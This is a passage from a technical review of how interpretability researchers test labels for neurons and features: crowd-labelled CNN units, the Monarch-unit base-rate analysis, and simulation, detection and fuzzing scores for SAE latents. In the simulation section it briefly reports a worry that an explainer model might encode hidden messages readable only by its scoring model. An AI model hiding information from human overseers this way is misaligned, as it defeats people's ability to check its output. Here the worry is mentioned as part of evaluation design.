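The procedure removes some of the bias of the older practice because it covers all units and the workers had no theory of the network to defend. But the worker who chose the name also judged whether the images fitted it, and could choose whichever name fitted the most images. The only images from outside the top 60 were three that the unit responded to very negatively, and workers had to reject them before they could submit an answer. These would catch a careless worker but would be unlikely to reveal a wrong name. If a worker wrote "lamp" for a unit that responds to any bright, rounded shape, the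 test would need an image of something like a moon or a balloon to expose the mistake.

A later check of the names was also limited to highly activating patches. Bau and colleagues showed new raters 15 of these patches for each unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the labels from Network Dissection. In the first layer, they accepted 82% and 37%. So people mostly agreed with each other about the top patches, especially in deep layers, but the check did not cover the rest of the dataset.

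Zhou and colleagues also tested some of the units' names on a wider range of images. They used 8,220 photographs in which people had outlined every object, and measured how well units in the scene network's last pooling layer located the objects they were named after. Lee and colleagues did not run this test in their work on object parts. Zhou and colleagues describe the performance of many units as "very high" and plot precision against recall for some of the objects. They also note that 115 of the layer's 256 units did not detect objects.

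### The Monarch unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined what a unit's top 60 images leave out. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They picked units at random from the last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it, where each unit takes input from the entire previous layer. They used ImageNet's category labels instead of crowd workers, so a unit's precision was the largest share of its top 60 images that belonged to a single category.

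Unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer looked like an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies. Of its top 60 images, 59 showed Monarchs. The dataset contained 1,241 Monarchs, though, so high precision went with very low recall:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{59}{60}\approx 0.98,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{59}{1241}\approx 0.05 .$$

Even a perfect detector would have a recall of 0.05 here, because 60 images can contain at most 60 Monarchs, so the low recall doesn't by itself count against the unit. The calculation does show how little the test covers. A unit that ranks every Monarch above every other image gets nearly the same precision as one that responds to 59 unusually vivid Monarchs and ignores the rest.

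Unit 1199's activation on Monarch images ranged from 0 to 95, with an average of 39, and 72 of the images did not activate it at all. Because precision covered only the top 60 images, Gale and colleagues also counted how many images in a category activated a unit more strongly than every image outside it. For the best unit they found, in the second fully connected layer, only 8% of the Monarch images did so, although the unit's precision in the top 60 was 0.97. At least one image from another category activated it more strongly than the remaining 92% did.

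A single image from another category can greatly lower this score, even if the unit responded correctly. A photograph labelled "daisy" would count against a unit for Monarch butterflies even if a Monarch were sitting on the flower. But the researchers found a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the images to come from other categories, which should largely remove this problem.

They also examined a popular selectivity index that compares a unit's mean activation on one category, $\mu_A$, with its mean on everything else, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

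$$\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}} .$$

Of the 2,239 units examined in the second fully connected layer, 1,487 scored above 0.9 on this index, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The index can be high simply because most images barely activate the unit. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans made up the largest share of its top images, at 14%. A researcher could have labeled it a maypole, chainsaw or orangutan unit, depending on the measure.

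### Why nearly all the alarms were false

The most striking number in the paper is a "false alarm rate" above 99%. Gale and colleagues chose a threshold for each unit by maximizing its informedness,

$$\text{informedness}=\text{recall}+\text{specificity}-1,$$

where specificity is the share of images from other categories that fall below the threshold. Unit 1199 reached 0.82. They then report that over 99% of the images above this threshold were not Monarchs.

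The term is confusing, because their methods section defines the false alarm rate as the share of *other images* that exceed the threshold. Call this share $F$ and the recall $R$. Informedness is then $R-F$, so at 0.82 the value of $F$ can't be more than 0.18. The figure of 99% is something else, namely the share of *images above the threshold* that are not Monarchs, which is 1 minus the precision. This share depends heavily on how common Monarchs are. If they make up a fraction $\pi$ of the dataset,

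$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

Here $\pi$ is 1,241 out of 721,536, or about 0.17%. Suppose the threshold lets through 90% of the Monarchs and 8% of everything else, which would give an informedness of 0.82. The same unit with the same threshold produces very different shares of false alarms in two test sets:

| Test set | Monarchs above threshold | Other images above threshold | Share that are not Monarchs |
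|---|---|---|---|
| All 721,536 images | 1,117 | about 57,600 | 98% |
| 1,241 Monarchs and 1,241 others | 1,117 | 99 | 8% |

This is the base-rate effect. When a category is rare, even a small error rate on everything else produces more false alarms than the category has members. At a recall of 90%, the unit would have to exclude more than 99.8% of the other images for most images above the threshold to be Monarchs. The reported figure seems slightly too high. Because 72 Monarchs did not activate unit 1199, its recall can't exceed 94%. With an informedness of 0.82, this limits the share of false alarms to just under 99%. For the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, the limit is about 98%.

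The choice of threshold adds to the effect. Informedness gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of specificity, but in this dataset the first is about 12 Monarchs and the second about 7,200 other images. If the category is rare, a threshold chosen by informedness will almost always admit many other images. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms, with the top 60 images of unit 1199 as the extreme case.

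So the 99% is weak evidence that the unit has little to do with Monarchs. In the example, Monarchs are 11 times as common above the threshold as in the whole dataset. The name "Monarch detector" still overstates what the unit can do, because Monarchs are rare among the images the network has to classify, and anyone who used this unit alone to find them would get either many misses or many false alarms. Gale and colleagues suggest that a detector should at least have a threshold at which it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Their summary scores don't settle whether any unit meets this standard, because they cover thresholds with almost no errors and thresholds that maximize informedness, but not the ones in between. They describe unit 1199 more modestly, and with better support, as responding to some unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other categories.

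Base rates also matter for their test of Network Dissection. They tested units that the method had labelled "bus" in two later image classifiers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed buses. For one VGG-16 unit with a high IoU, 53 of the top 100 images were buses. That fails the 75% rule, but it is about 180 times the share expected by chance. The label is harder to defend for the "bus" unit with the highest IoU in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. Its average activation was three times as high on buses as on other images, but none of its top 100 images showed a bus, so a person naming the unit from those images would not have chosen "bus".

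### What people saw in generated images

Gale and colleagues also asked people to judge images made by activation maximization. They used a version in which a second network generates realistic images, and made 100 for each unit. Five or six volunteers looked at each panel and said whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common and, if so, named it.

| Layer of AlexNet | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Name matched the category of the most activating photograph |
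|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| First fully connected | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The last column covers only the units in the column before it. For one unit in the convolutional layer, everyone saw dogs. The photograph that activated it most did show a retriever, but its selectivity index was highest for the category "monitor".

The output layer is a useful control because training assigns each of its units to a known category. Volunteers consistently recognized an object for only 59.3% of these units, so the test misses many units whose category is known. If it missed units in the other two layers at the same rate, the corrected figures for those layers would be about 7% and 5%, which is still very low.

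These figures don't contradict the 60% of units that passed in the study by Zhou and colleagues, because the two tests had different criteria for passing. Zhou's crowd workers could answer "wood" or "horizontal lines", while Gale and colleagues trained their volunteers to say no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. The crowd workers also saw pieces of real photographs, while the volunteers saw synthetic images. The low figures are strong evidence that units inside AlexNet don't commonly stand for whole objects, but much weaker evidence that the units have no describable theme.

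None of these tests measured what the network uses a unit for. Gale and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing the most selective units tended to damage recognition of the matching categories more than recognition of others, which suggests some connection between a unit's selectivity and its function. *Selectivity in neural networks* (2021), a thesis from the same group at the University of Bristol, also found a connection, but a weak one. The category whose recognition depended most on a unit was rarely the one the unit was most selective for, so an accurate description of the images that activate a unit can still suggest the wrong function.

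## How do simulation, detection and fuzzing score an explanation?

Gale and colleagues could test the name "Monarch butterfly" on 721,536 photographs because people had already sorted ImageNet into categories. Nobody has sorted web text into categories like "common idioms" or "words for going back", so to test such a description, someone has to read new texts and decide which ones fit. For an SAE with a million latents, this has to be done a million times. Automated scoring gives the reading to a language model, called the scorer. The scorer uses the description to predict where the feature fires, and a program compares the predictions with the recorded activations.

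In simulation, the scorer predicts a number for every token. In detection, it answers yes or no for a whole text, and in fuzzing, it does so for some marked tokens. A wrong description can score badly on one of these tests and very well on another.

### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), a team at OpenAI, introduced simulation in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, and to score the explanations. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

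1. The researchers run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and record every neuron's activation on every token.
2. For each neuron, they take the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. The explainer gets these as a list of tokens, each with its activation, and writes a short description.
3. The scorer gets the description and some new excerpts without activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
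4. A program pools the tokens from all the new excerpts and computes the correlation between predicted and true activations.

Each description is scored on new excerpts, so it gets no credit for fitting the five it came from. This improves on the study by Zhou and colleagues, where the crowd worker who named a unit also judged the name on the same 60 images.

If $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$, $s_t$ the predicted one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ their averages over all the pooled tokens, the simulation score is

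$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\;\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}} .$$

It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose the true activations on six tokens are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2, 0) and the scorer predicts (0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 2). The averages are 1.67 and 1.33, the numerator is 34.67, and the two sums of squares are 51.33 and 29.33, so

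$$r=\frac{34.67}{\sqrt{51.33\times 29.33}}\approx 0.89 .$$

The scorer missed one of the two tokens on which the neuron fired and wrongly predicted an activation on another, but it still gets 0.89 because it predicted the strong activation. If it had predicted only the strong activation, with (0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0), the score would be 0.97. If it had predicted only the weak one, with (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0), the score would be 0.05. A simulation score therefore depends mostly on whether the description accounts for the strongest activations. It doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so multiplying them all by ten would not change it.

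### Top-and-random excerpts

The score also depends on which excerpts are in the pool. Cunningham and colleagues applied the procedure to SAE latents, rescaling activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They scored each latent on five top-activating fragments that the explainer had not seen and five random fragments in which the latent's activation varied, which is called top-and-random scoring. Each fragment had 64 tokens, for a total of 640 per latent.

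Random text alone would be a fairer sample, but 640 tokens are too few. A latent that fires strongly on one token in 10,000 would do so in only about 6% of such samples. In the rest, the score would depend entirely on weak activations, which tend to be harder to predict. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) add that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple description that covers all its activations. A top-and-random score gives some idea of how well the method would work if each neuron had a single meaning.

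The mixture makes the test easier, though. Activations are mostly large in the top fragments and small in the random ones, so after pooling, the scorer can raise the score just by telling the two kinds of fragment apart. When Cunningham and colleagues repeated their scoring with random fragments only, the scores dropped significantly. Latents still scored higher than the alternatives tested, such as single neurons and random directions, especially in early layers.

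Bills and colleagues also had a stricter measure, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the model is running. Let $m(x)$ be the model's predictions of the next token throughout a text $x$, $m(x,n{=}s)$ its predictions when neuron $n$ takes the simulated activations, and $m(x,n{=}\mu)$ its predictions when the neuron stays at its average. The score is

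$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x,n{=}s)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x,n{=}\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]},$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the model's output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. Errors therefore count only as far as they affect what the model predicts. Because ablation is expensive, Bills and colleagues mostly reported the correlation, which Atkinson and Feucht say they had found to be a reasonable proxy.

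They also worried that one model might use a hidden code to write descriptions useful only to another model. To check this, they asked people to compare descriptions, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

### The neurons of GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 of these neurons each, or 307,200 in all. OpenAI's announcement of the same title reported that over 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also wrote that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 failed to understand many interesting neurons. A researcher who looked only at the highest-scoring neurons would therefore get an unrepresentative sample, though one biased differently from a hand-picked sample.

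A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple meaning or that the explainer missed its meaning. To see how much scores depended on using neurons as the unit, Bills and colleagues searched for directions that were easier to explain. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction so that its activations correlated better with the simulated ones, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, these directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This suggests that single neurons were a poor choice of unit. However, the high score is partly a result of adjusting each direction to fit its description, so 0.718 isn't comparable with the score of an unadjusted feature.

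Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues explained a random sample of 480 neurons again, with GPT-4 as the explainer and a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, as the scorer. These neurons scored 0.12 on average. Another sample, drawn from neurons that had originally scored above 0.35, averaged 0.23. The weaker scorer probably caused much of this drop, but the selection may have contributed, since some neurons may have passed 0.35 by luck.

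Five of the researchers also rated descriptions of such neurons from 1 to 5, without knowing which prompt had produced which description. They compared the descriptions with each neuron's activations on a website that OpenAI had published, and gave GPT-4's descriptions an average of about 4.4. Yet similar descriptions had led to poor predictions in simulation. Either the scorer was too weak to use good descriptions, or the display of activations made the descriptions look better than they were.

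Huang and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own score and found a precision of 0.64. More than a third of the inputs that fitted a description didn't activate the neuron, which is a reason to doubt the descriptions.

Simulation scores for SAE latents were better on average but still varied widely. Cunningham and colleagues listed the first five latents of one SAE by index, which is arbitrary, so they could not pick attractive ones. The scores were 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent with the negative score was described as "actions performed by a subject or object", which is vague enough to apply to most verbs.

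### Detection

Paulo and colleagues observe that an SAE latent is zero on nearly every token, so most of its variation comes from whether it fires, and much less from how strongly. They conclude that a good description should work as a classifier, separating the texts that activate the latent from those that don't. EleutherAI, the research organization where most of them worked, published an early version of their method in July 2024.

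For a detection score, the scorer gets the description and five short texts in random order, without activations or marked tokens. It returns a list of five ones and zeros, where a one means the text contains the described feature, and continues with the next five until it has judged all the texts.

To choose the positive items, the researchers sort all the texts in which the latent fires by activation strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles), and take the same number from each. The negatives are a random sample of texts in which the latent doesn't fire. The 2024 version used five positives per decile, or 50 in total, and 20 negatives. The later paper's main experiments used 100 positives and 100 negatives.

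Sampling by decile addresses the problem that Gale and colleagues found with a unit's top 60 images. A name that fits only the strongest activations would score well on the top decile but badly on the other nine, and all ten count equally.

The usual summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{positives accepted}}{\text{all positives}}+\frac{\text{negatives rejected}}{\text{all negatives}}\right).$$

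If a scorer accepts 40 of 50 positives and 5 of 50 negatives, it has rejected 45 negatives, and the result is

$$\tfrac12\,(0.80+0.90)=0.85 .$$

A scorer that accepts every text gets 0.5, and one that guesses gets 0.5 on average. With plain accuracy, accepting every text would have scored 71% on the 2024 test, because 50 of its 70 texts were positives. When Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer descriptions unrelated to the latent, the median detection score was 0.51, compared with 0.74 for the real descriptions.

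A score of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of the texts a description picks out will activate the latent. Suppose the latent fires on one text in 1,000, and the scorer reads a million texts. There are 1,000 positives, of which it accepts 800. It also accepts 10% of the 999,000 negatives, or 99,900 texts. The share of accepted texts that really activate the latent is

$$\frac{800}{800+99{,}900}\approx 0.8\% .$$

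This base-rate effect also produced nearly all the false alarms for the Monarch unit. For half the accepted texts to be real, the scorer could wrongly accept no more than about 0.08% of the negatives. A test with 50 negatives is far too small to measure a rate that low. Even if the scorer rejected all 50, its true error rate on negatives could be nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

The rarity assumed here is realistic, since Paulo and colleagues write that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the data. A detection score is still useful for comparing descriptions, but it is a poor guide to how well a description would work for searching a large collection of text.

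### Fuzzing

Detection tests whether a description fits a text, but not whether it identifies the right words in it. In fuzzing, the researchers put delimiters around some tokens, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. If a latent fires on idioms, a correct item might be "he was over the moon to find" with "over the moon" marked. An incorrect one would mark three other tokens, such as "he", "was" and "find". The instructions require every marked token to fit the description.

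Versions of fuzzing differ in how they make incorrect items. In EleutherAI's 2024 version, the latent fires in both the correct and the incorrect texts. For each decile, the researchers marked five texts correctly and two incorrectly, giving 50 correct and 20 incorrect items. In each incorrect item, they marked random tokens on which the latent doesn't fire, matching the average number of marked tokens across all examples. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions and scores of latents, describes a version that marks random tokens in texts where the latent doesn't fire.

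The meaning of a high fuzzing score depends on where the incorrect items come from. If all the texts activate the latent, their subject doesn't help the scorer, which has to know which tokens matter. If the incorrect items come from unrelated texts, the scorer can reject them by subject, whatever tokens are marked. A description with the right subject but the wrong words could then score well on fuzzing too.

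Fuzzing also uses balanced accuracy. Suppose a scorer accepts 45 of the 50 correctly marked texts but rejects only 8 of the 20 incorrect ones. Its plain accuracy is 53 out of 70, or 76%, while its balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{45}{50}+\tfrac{8}{20}\right)=0.65 .$$

EleutherAI found a weakness like the one in this example. Detection and fuzzing largely agreed on correctly marked texts, but fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the scorer, Llama 3 70B, and called this concerning because marks on random tokens should be easy to spot.

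Some errors may come from the wording of the descriptions. Paulo and colleagues' prompts include solved examples for the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In the detection example, a text about a tackle and a guard counts as a match, but one about a defensive end does not. In the fuzzing example, marks on "running backs" and on the "end" of "Defensive end" count as correct. Neither the word "specifically" nor the solved examples make clear whether other positions count. The scorer has to return a one or a zero without being able to ask what the description meant.

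### Agreement with each other and with people

Paulo and colleagues computed several scores for the same 800 descriptions and compared how each score ranked them. They also had people rate 81 descriptions against 700 texts in total, on a scale from 1 ("not related to the text") to 4 ("describes the activation of the tokens"). The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order.

| Score | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
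|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | – | 0.60 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the description and the texts into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the lists are. Surprisal scoring measures how much the description helps a language model predict the words of a text. Both methods also aim to use little compute, but their scores agree much less with people's judgments.

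Fuzzing probably agrees with simulation because both depend on which tokens the latent fires on. Fuzzing also correlates best with the human ratings, but with only 81 descriptions, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06 or 0.07, so its lead over simulation and detection could be due to chance. The rating scale covers only how well a description fits a given text, so a description that also fits thousands of texts where the latent doesn't fire could earn a 4 every time. Agreement with these ratings is therefore weak evidence that a score catches descriptions that are too broad.

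The three scores agree better when averaged over many latents than they do on individual ones. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared SAEs with skip transcoders, related networks trained to reproduce a model component's output from its input. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, the SAE latents scored 80.5% on fuzzing, 75.8% on detection and 0.35 on simulation, while the skip transcoder latents scored 84.6%, 79.6% and 0.44. All three scores were also higher for skip transcoders in the other four comparisons, so the choice of score didn't affect the ranking.

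A single latent can score very differently on fuzzing and detection. Paulo and colleagues describe one with a fuzzing score of 0.90 and a detection score of 0.43, which is below chance. According to its description, the latent responds to verbs that connect a subject with further details, often in formal writing. It fires on phrases like "is needed" and "is technically". When these words were marked, the scorer correctly accepted them. Without marks, it had to decide which texts contain such a verb, and nearly every English text does. It rejected some texts that activate the latent and accepted some that don't. The description identifies the kind of word but gives almost no information about the context.

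Another latent, described as firing on web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer could easily tell a marked web address from other marked text. In simulation, it also had to predict which pieces of the address the latent fired on, which the description doesn't specify. The description is adequate for someone who only needs to know what kind of text the latent responds to, but not for someone studying how the model processes a web address.

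### What a score costs

EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that explaining and scoring the 1.5 million latents in a set of GPT-2 SAEs would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

These low totals seem to cover very little testing. EleutherAI's price list for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives $3,400 per million latents for writing the descriptions and $2,540 for detection or fuzzing, or about $8,900 in total for 1.5 million latents. But the scoring price covers only one prompt with five texts per latent. A full detection test uses 70 texts, which would take 14 prompts, so detection alone would cost about $53,000 at that rate. The cost of simulation would rise in proportion, so the comparison between methods still holds.

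Paulo and colleagues later gave prices for 100 texts per latent:

| Cost of scoring 100,000 latents | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens in one pass | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

One-pass simulation needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its prompt, which companies that sell access to leading closed models don't provide. Llama and Claude gave similar detection and fuzzing scores for the same descriptions, but Claude's simulation scores were higher on average. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the price of detection using Llama with that of simulation using Claude, which is at least 50 times as high.

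Detection and fuzzing take less compute than simulation, so researchers can use them to score more latents. In the transcoder study, the researchers ran detection and fuzzing on 500 latents for each network but simulation on only 50. They can also test each latent on texts from all ten deciles, whereas simulation might be limited to ten fragments.

### Too broad and too narrow

EleutherAI uses a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to illustrate the two ways a description can fail. The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, because it covers every activating text but also many others. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, because it covers only activating texts but misses those with "won't".

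Suppose half of the activating texts contain "don't stop" and half "won't stop", and a perfect scorer applies each description literally. Its detection score depends on where the negatives come from:

| Description | Random negatives | Negatives that all contain "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the word "stop" (too broad) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

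Hardly any random negatives contain "stop", so with them the broad description scores as high as the correct one and higher than the narrow one. If the negatives are other uses of "stop", as in "the bus stop", the broad description does no better than guessing. Fuzzing with random wrong marks doesn't reveal the error, because the scorer accepts marks on "stop" and rejects marks on other words, just as it would with the correct description.

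Simulation might seem better placed to catch the error, because the scorer commits itself on every token. If activations are rare and all of the same strength, and the predictions are too, the correlation is roughly

$$r\approx\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}} .$$

This formula penalizes a description equally for being too narrow or too broad. The narrow description has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores about 0.71. The broad description would score the same if the feature fired on only half of the "stop"s in the excerpts. But nearly every "stop" in top-activating excerpts follows "don't" or "won't", and random excerpts rarely contain the word, so the broad description's measured precision and score are both close to 1. EleutherAI therefore calls simulation "biased toward recall" and acknowledges a similar problem with its own scores when the negative examples are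 random.

Someone therefore has to supply better counterexamples. EleutherAI and Paulo et al. both suggest taking them from texts that activate similar latents, those whose directions in the SAE's decoder nearly coincide. Paulo et al. cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of descriptions couldn't be used to distinguish similar latents.

EleutherAI also had a language model write ten texts from a description and checked whether they activated the latent. Among 300 descriptions, a significant fraction produced texts that didn't. A description that omits an essential part of the context would fail this test, but the model may also have written texts that didn't fit the description. If the model happened to write only sentences with "don't stop", even the broad description would pass.

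### Purity and effects on the output

*FADE* (Puri and colleagues, 2025) separates some of these errors by reporting four measures instead of one. Responsiveness measures how well a feature responds to texts that express the described concept, and purity measures how far its activations are limited to such texts. The narrow description of the "stop" latent would have low purity, because the latent also fires after "won't". The broad description would have low responsiveness if the test texts included enough other uses of "stop". Clarity tests whether texts written from the description activate the feature, and faithfulness concerns the feature's effect on the model's output.

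*Semantic Regexes* (2025) adapts these measures. A language model rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how strongly it matches the description, and the researchers discard every text rated 1 before computing purity and responsiveness. This removes uncertain judgements, but also the borderline texts, which could have helped most to show where a concept ends.

Simulation by correlation, detection and fuzzing all test whether a description predicts when a feature fires. For its effects, Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring. They have the model write text once normally and once with the feature's activation changed, and measure how much more probable the description $z$ becomes, according to the scorer, after it reads the changed text:

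$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid\text{changed text})-\log p(z\mid\text{normal text})\big].$$

A strong enough intervention can make any feature look interpretable, for example by making the model repeat one word, so the researchers compare features only at equal intervention strength, measured by how much the model's predictions change. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The latent that makes the model produce words about reputation, for instance, had a detection score of only 0.6.

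## Can a feature be scored without describing it in words?

A low simulation, detection or fuzzing score is ambiguous because the feature may have no clear meaning, or it may have one that the explainer missed or worded badly. One way to avoid this ambiguity is to score the feature without a description. A judge gets several examples that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. If the judge usually succeeds, the activating examples probably have something recognizable in common, even if nobody can put it into words.

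### Word intrusion

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test of this kind for topic models. A topic model learns topics from a large collection of documents. Each topic gives every word a probability, and the model treats each document as a mixture of topics. Most papers on these models printed example topics or simply asserted that the topics were meaningful. Numerical comparisons usually measured how well each model predicted the words of new documents.

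In the word intrusion task, a person sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic, and the sixth is the intruder. Most people quickly spot "apple" among "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". With "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" they can only guess, and a guess is right one time in six. The intruder is improbable in the topic being tested but probable in some other topic, so people can't reject it just for being a rare word. If $\omega_k$ is the intruder for topic $k$ and $i_{k,s}$ is the word chosen by person $s$ out of $S$ people, the topic's score is the share who chose correctly:

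$$\text{MP}_k=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}\big(i_{k,s}=\omega_k\big).$$

The alternative to the intrusion task is to ask people to rate a topic, usually on a three-point scale, as *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) explains. Someone who has already decided, wrongly, that a topic is about politics can give it the top rating and never discover the mistake. In the intrusion task, that belief helps only if it leads them to the word that doesn't belong.

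Chang and colleagues compared three types of topic model on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with eight crowd workers judging each set of words. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, predicted new documents best in most cases, but people found its topics the least coherent. Across all the models, better prediction tended to go with lower intrusion scores. The researchers suggest that finer-grained topics may fit the text better but be less useful to people.

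The paper also gives another possible explanation for the correlated topic model's result. Its intruders may have come from topics closely related to the one being tested, which would make them harder to spot even if the topic was coherent. The score therefore depends on the intruder as well as the topic.

A very low score can also be ambiguous. The top words of one topic were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, so at most one found the real one. Because most workers agreed on a theme that "taxis" didn't fit, the topic scored slightly below the 17% that a topic with no theme would score by chance.

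Researchers still use word intrusion. According to *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), they have mostly applied it to general collections of text, partly because human judges are expensive, and some have begun to use language models as judges.

### Blind tests of vision units

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) gave people a similar task for units in the middle layers of GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. Nobody told them what the unit was supposed to represent, and the network's recorded activations determined the right answer.

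In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images made by activation maximization. Without references, they were close to chance (50%). Grids of top-activating images therefore help people predict a unit's activation on new images. In a second experiment with 23 participants, people who knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't.

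Borowski and colleagues also compared units hand-picked for looking interpretable with randomly chosen ones. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that hand-picking was a minor problem. The evidence for this is limited because only ten people took part, and they were already right so often with photographs as references that their scores had little room to improve on hand-picked units. The two new photographs also came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation range, because the researchers wanted to measure the best possible performance. Participants could therefore still do very well on a unit with no clear pattern in the middle of its range.

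In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test with 767 randomly chosen units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks, and none of the newer ones beat GoogLeNet. The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by keeping the same references but taking the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations instead of the extremes.

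Accuracy had already dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it was close to chance. The units that people found easiest at the extremes were not reliably the ones that stayed easy. Gale and colleagues had found a similar problem with the Monarch unit, whose top 60 images poorly indicated how it responded to the other Monarchs.

People can also beat chance in a two-choice task without understanding the unit. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place, and chose the copy that activated the unit more. Participants who saw reference images of various kinds were right 66% to 68% of the time, but those who saw none were still right 60% of the time. Most of the improvement over chance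 therefore came from what people could guess without references, perhaps that hiding the main object affects the unit more than hiding some sky.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a similar problem in the design used by Borowski and colleagues. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what it responds to. Participants still did better than guessing, with 60.0% correct for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the network ViT-B/32, because they could rule out the photograph that resembled the *weakly* activating references.

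The size of this advantage affects comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new guessing baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 27 points above its own, so the ranking reverses.

### Similarity without a judge

Testing people is slow and expensive. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the participants with a calculation. For any unit or direction $u$, they took the five images $x_1,\dots,x_5$ that activated it most and measured how similar these were to one another:

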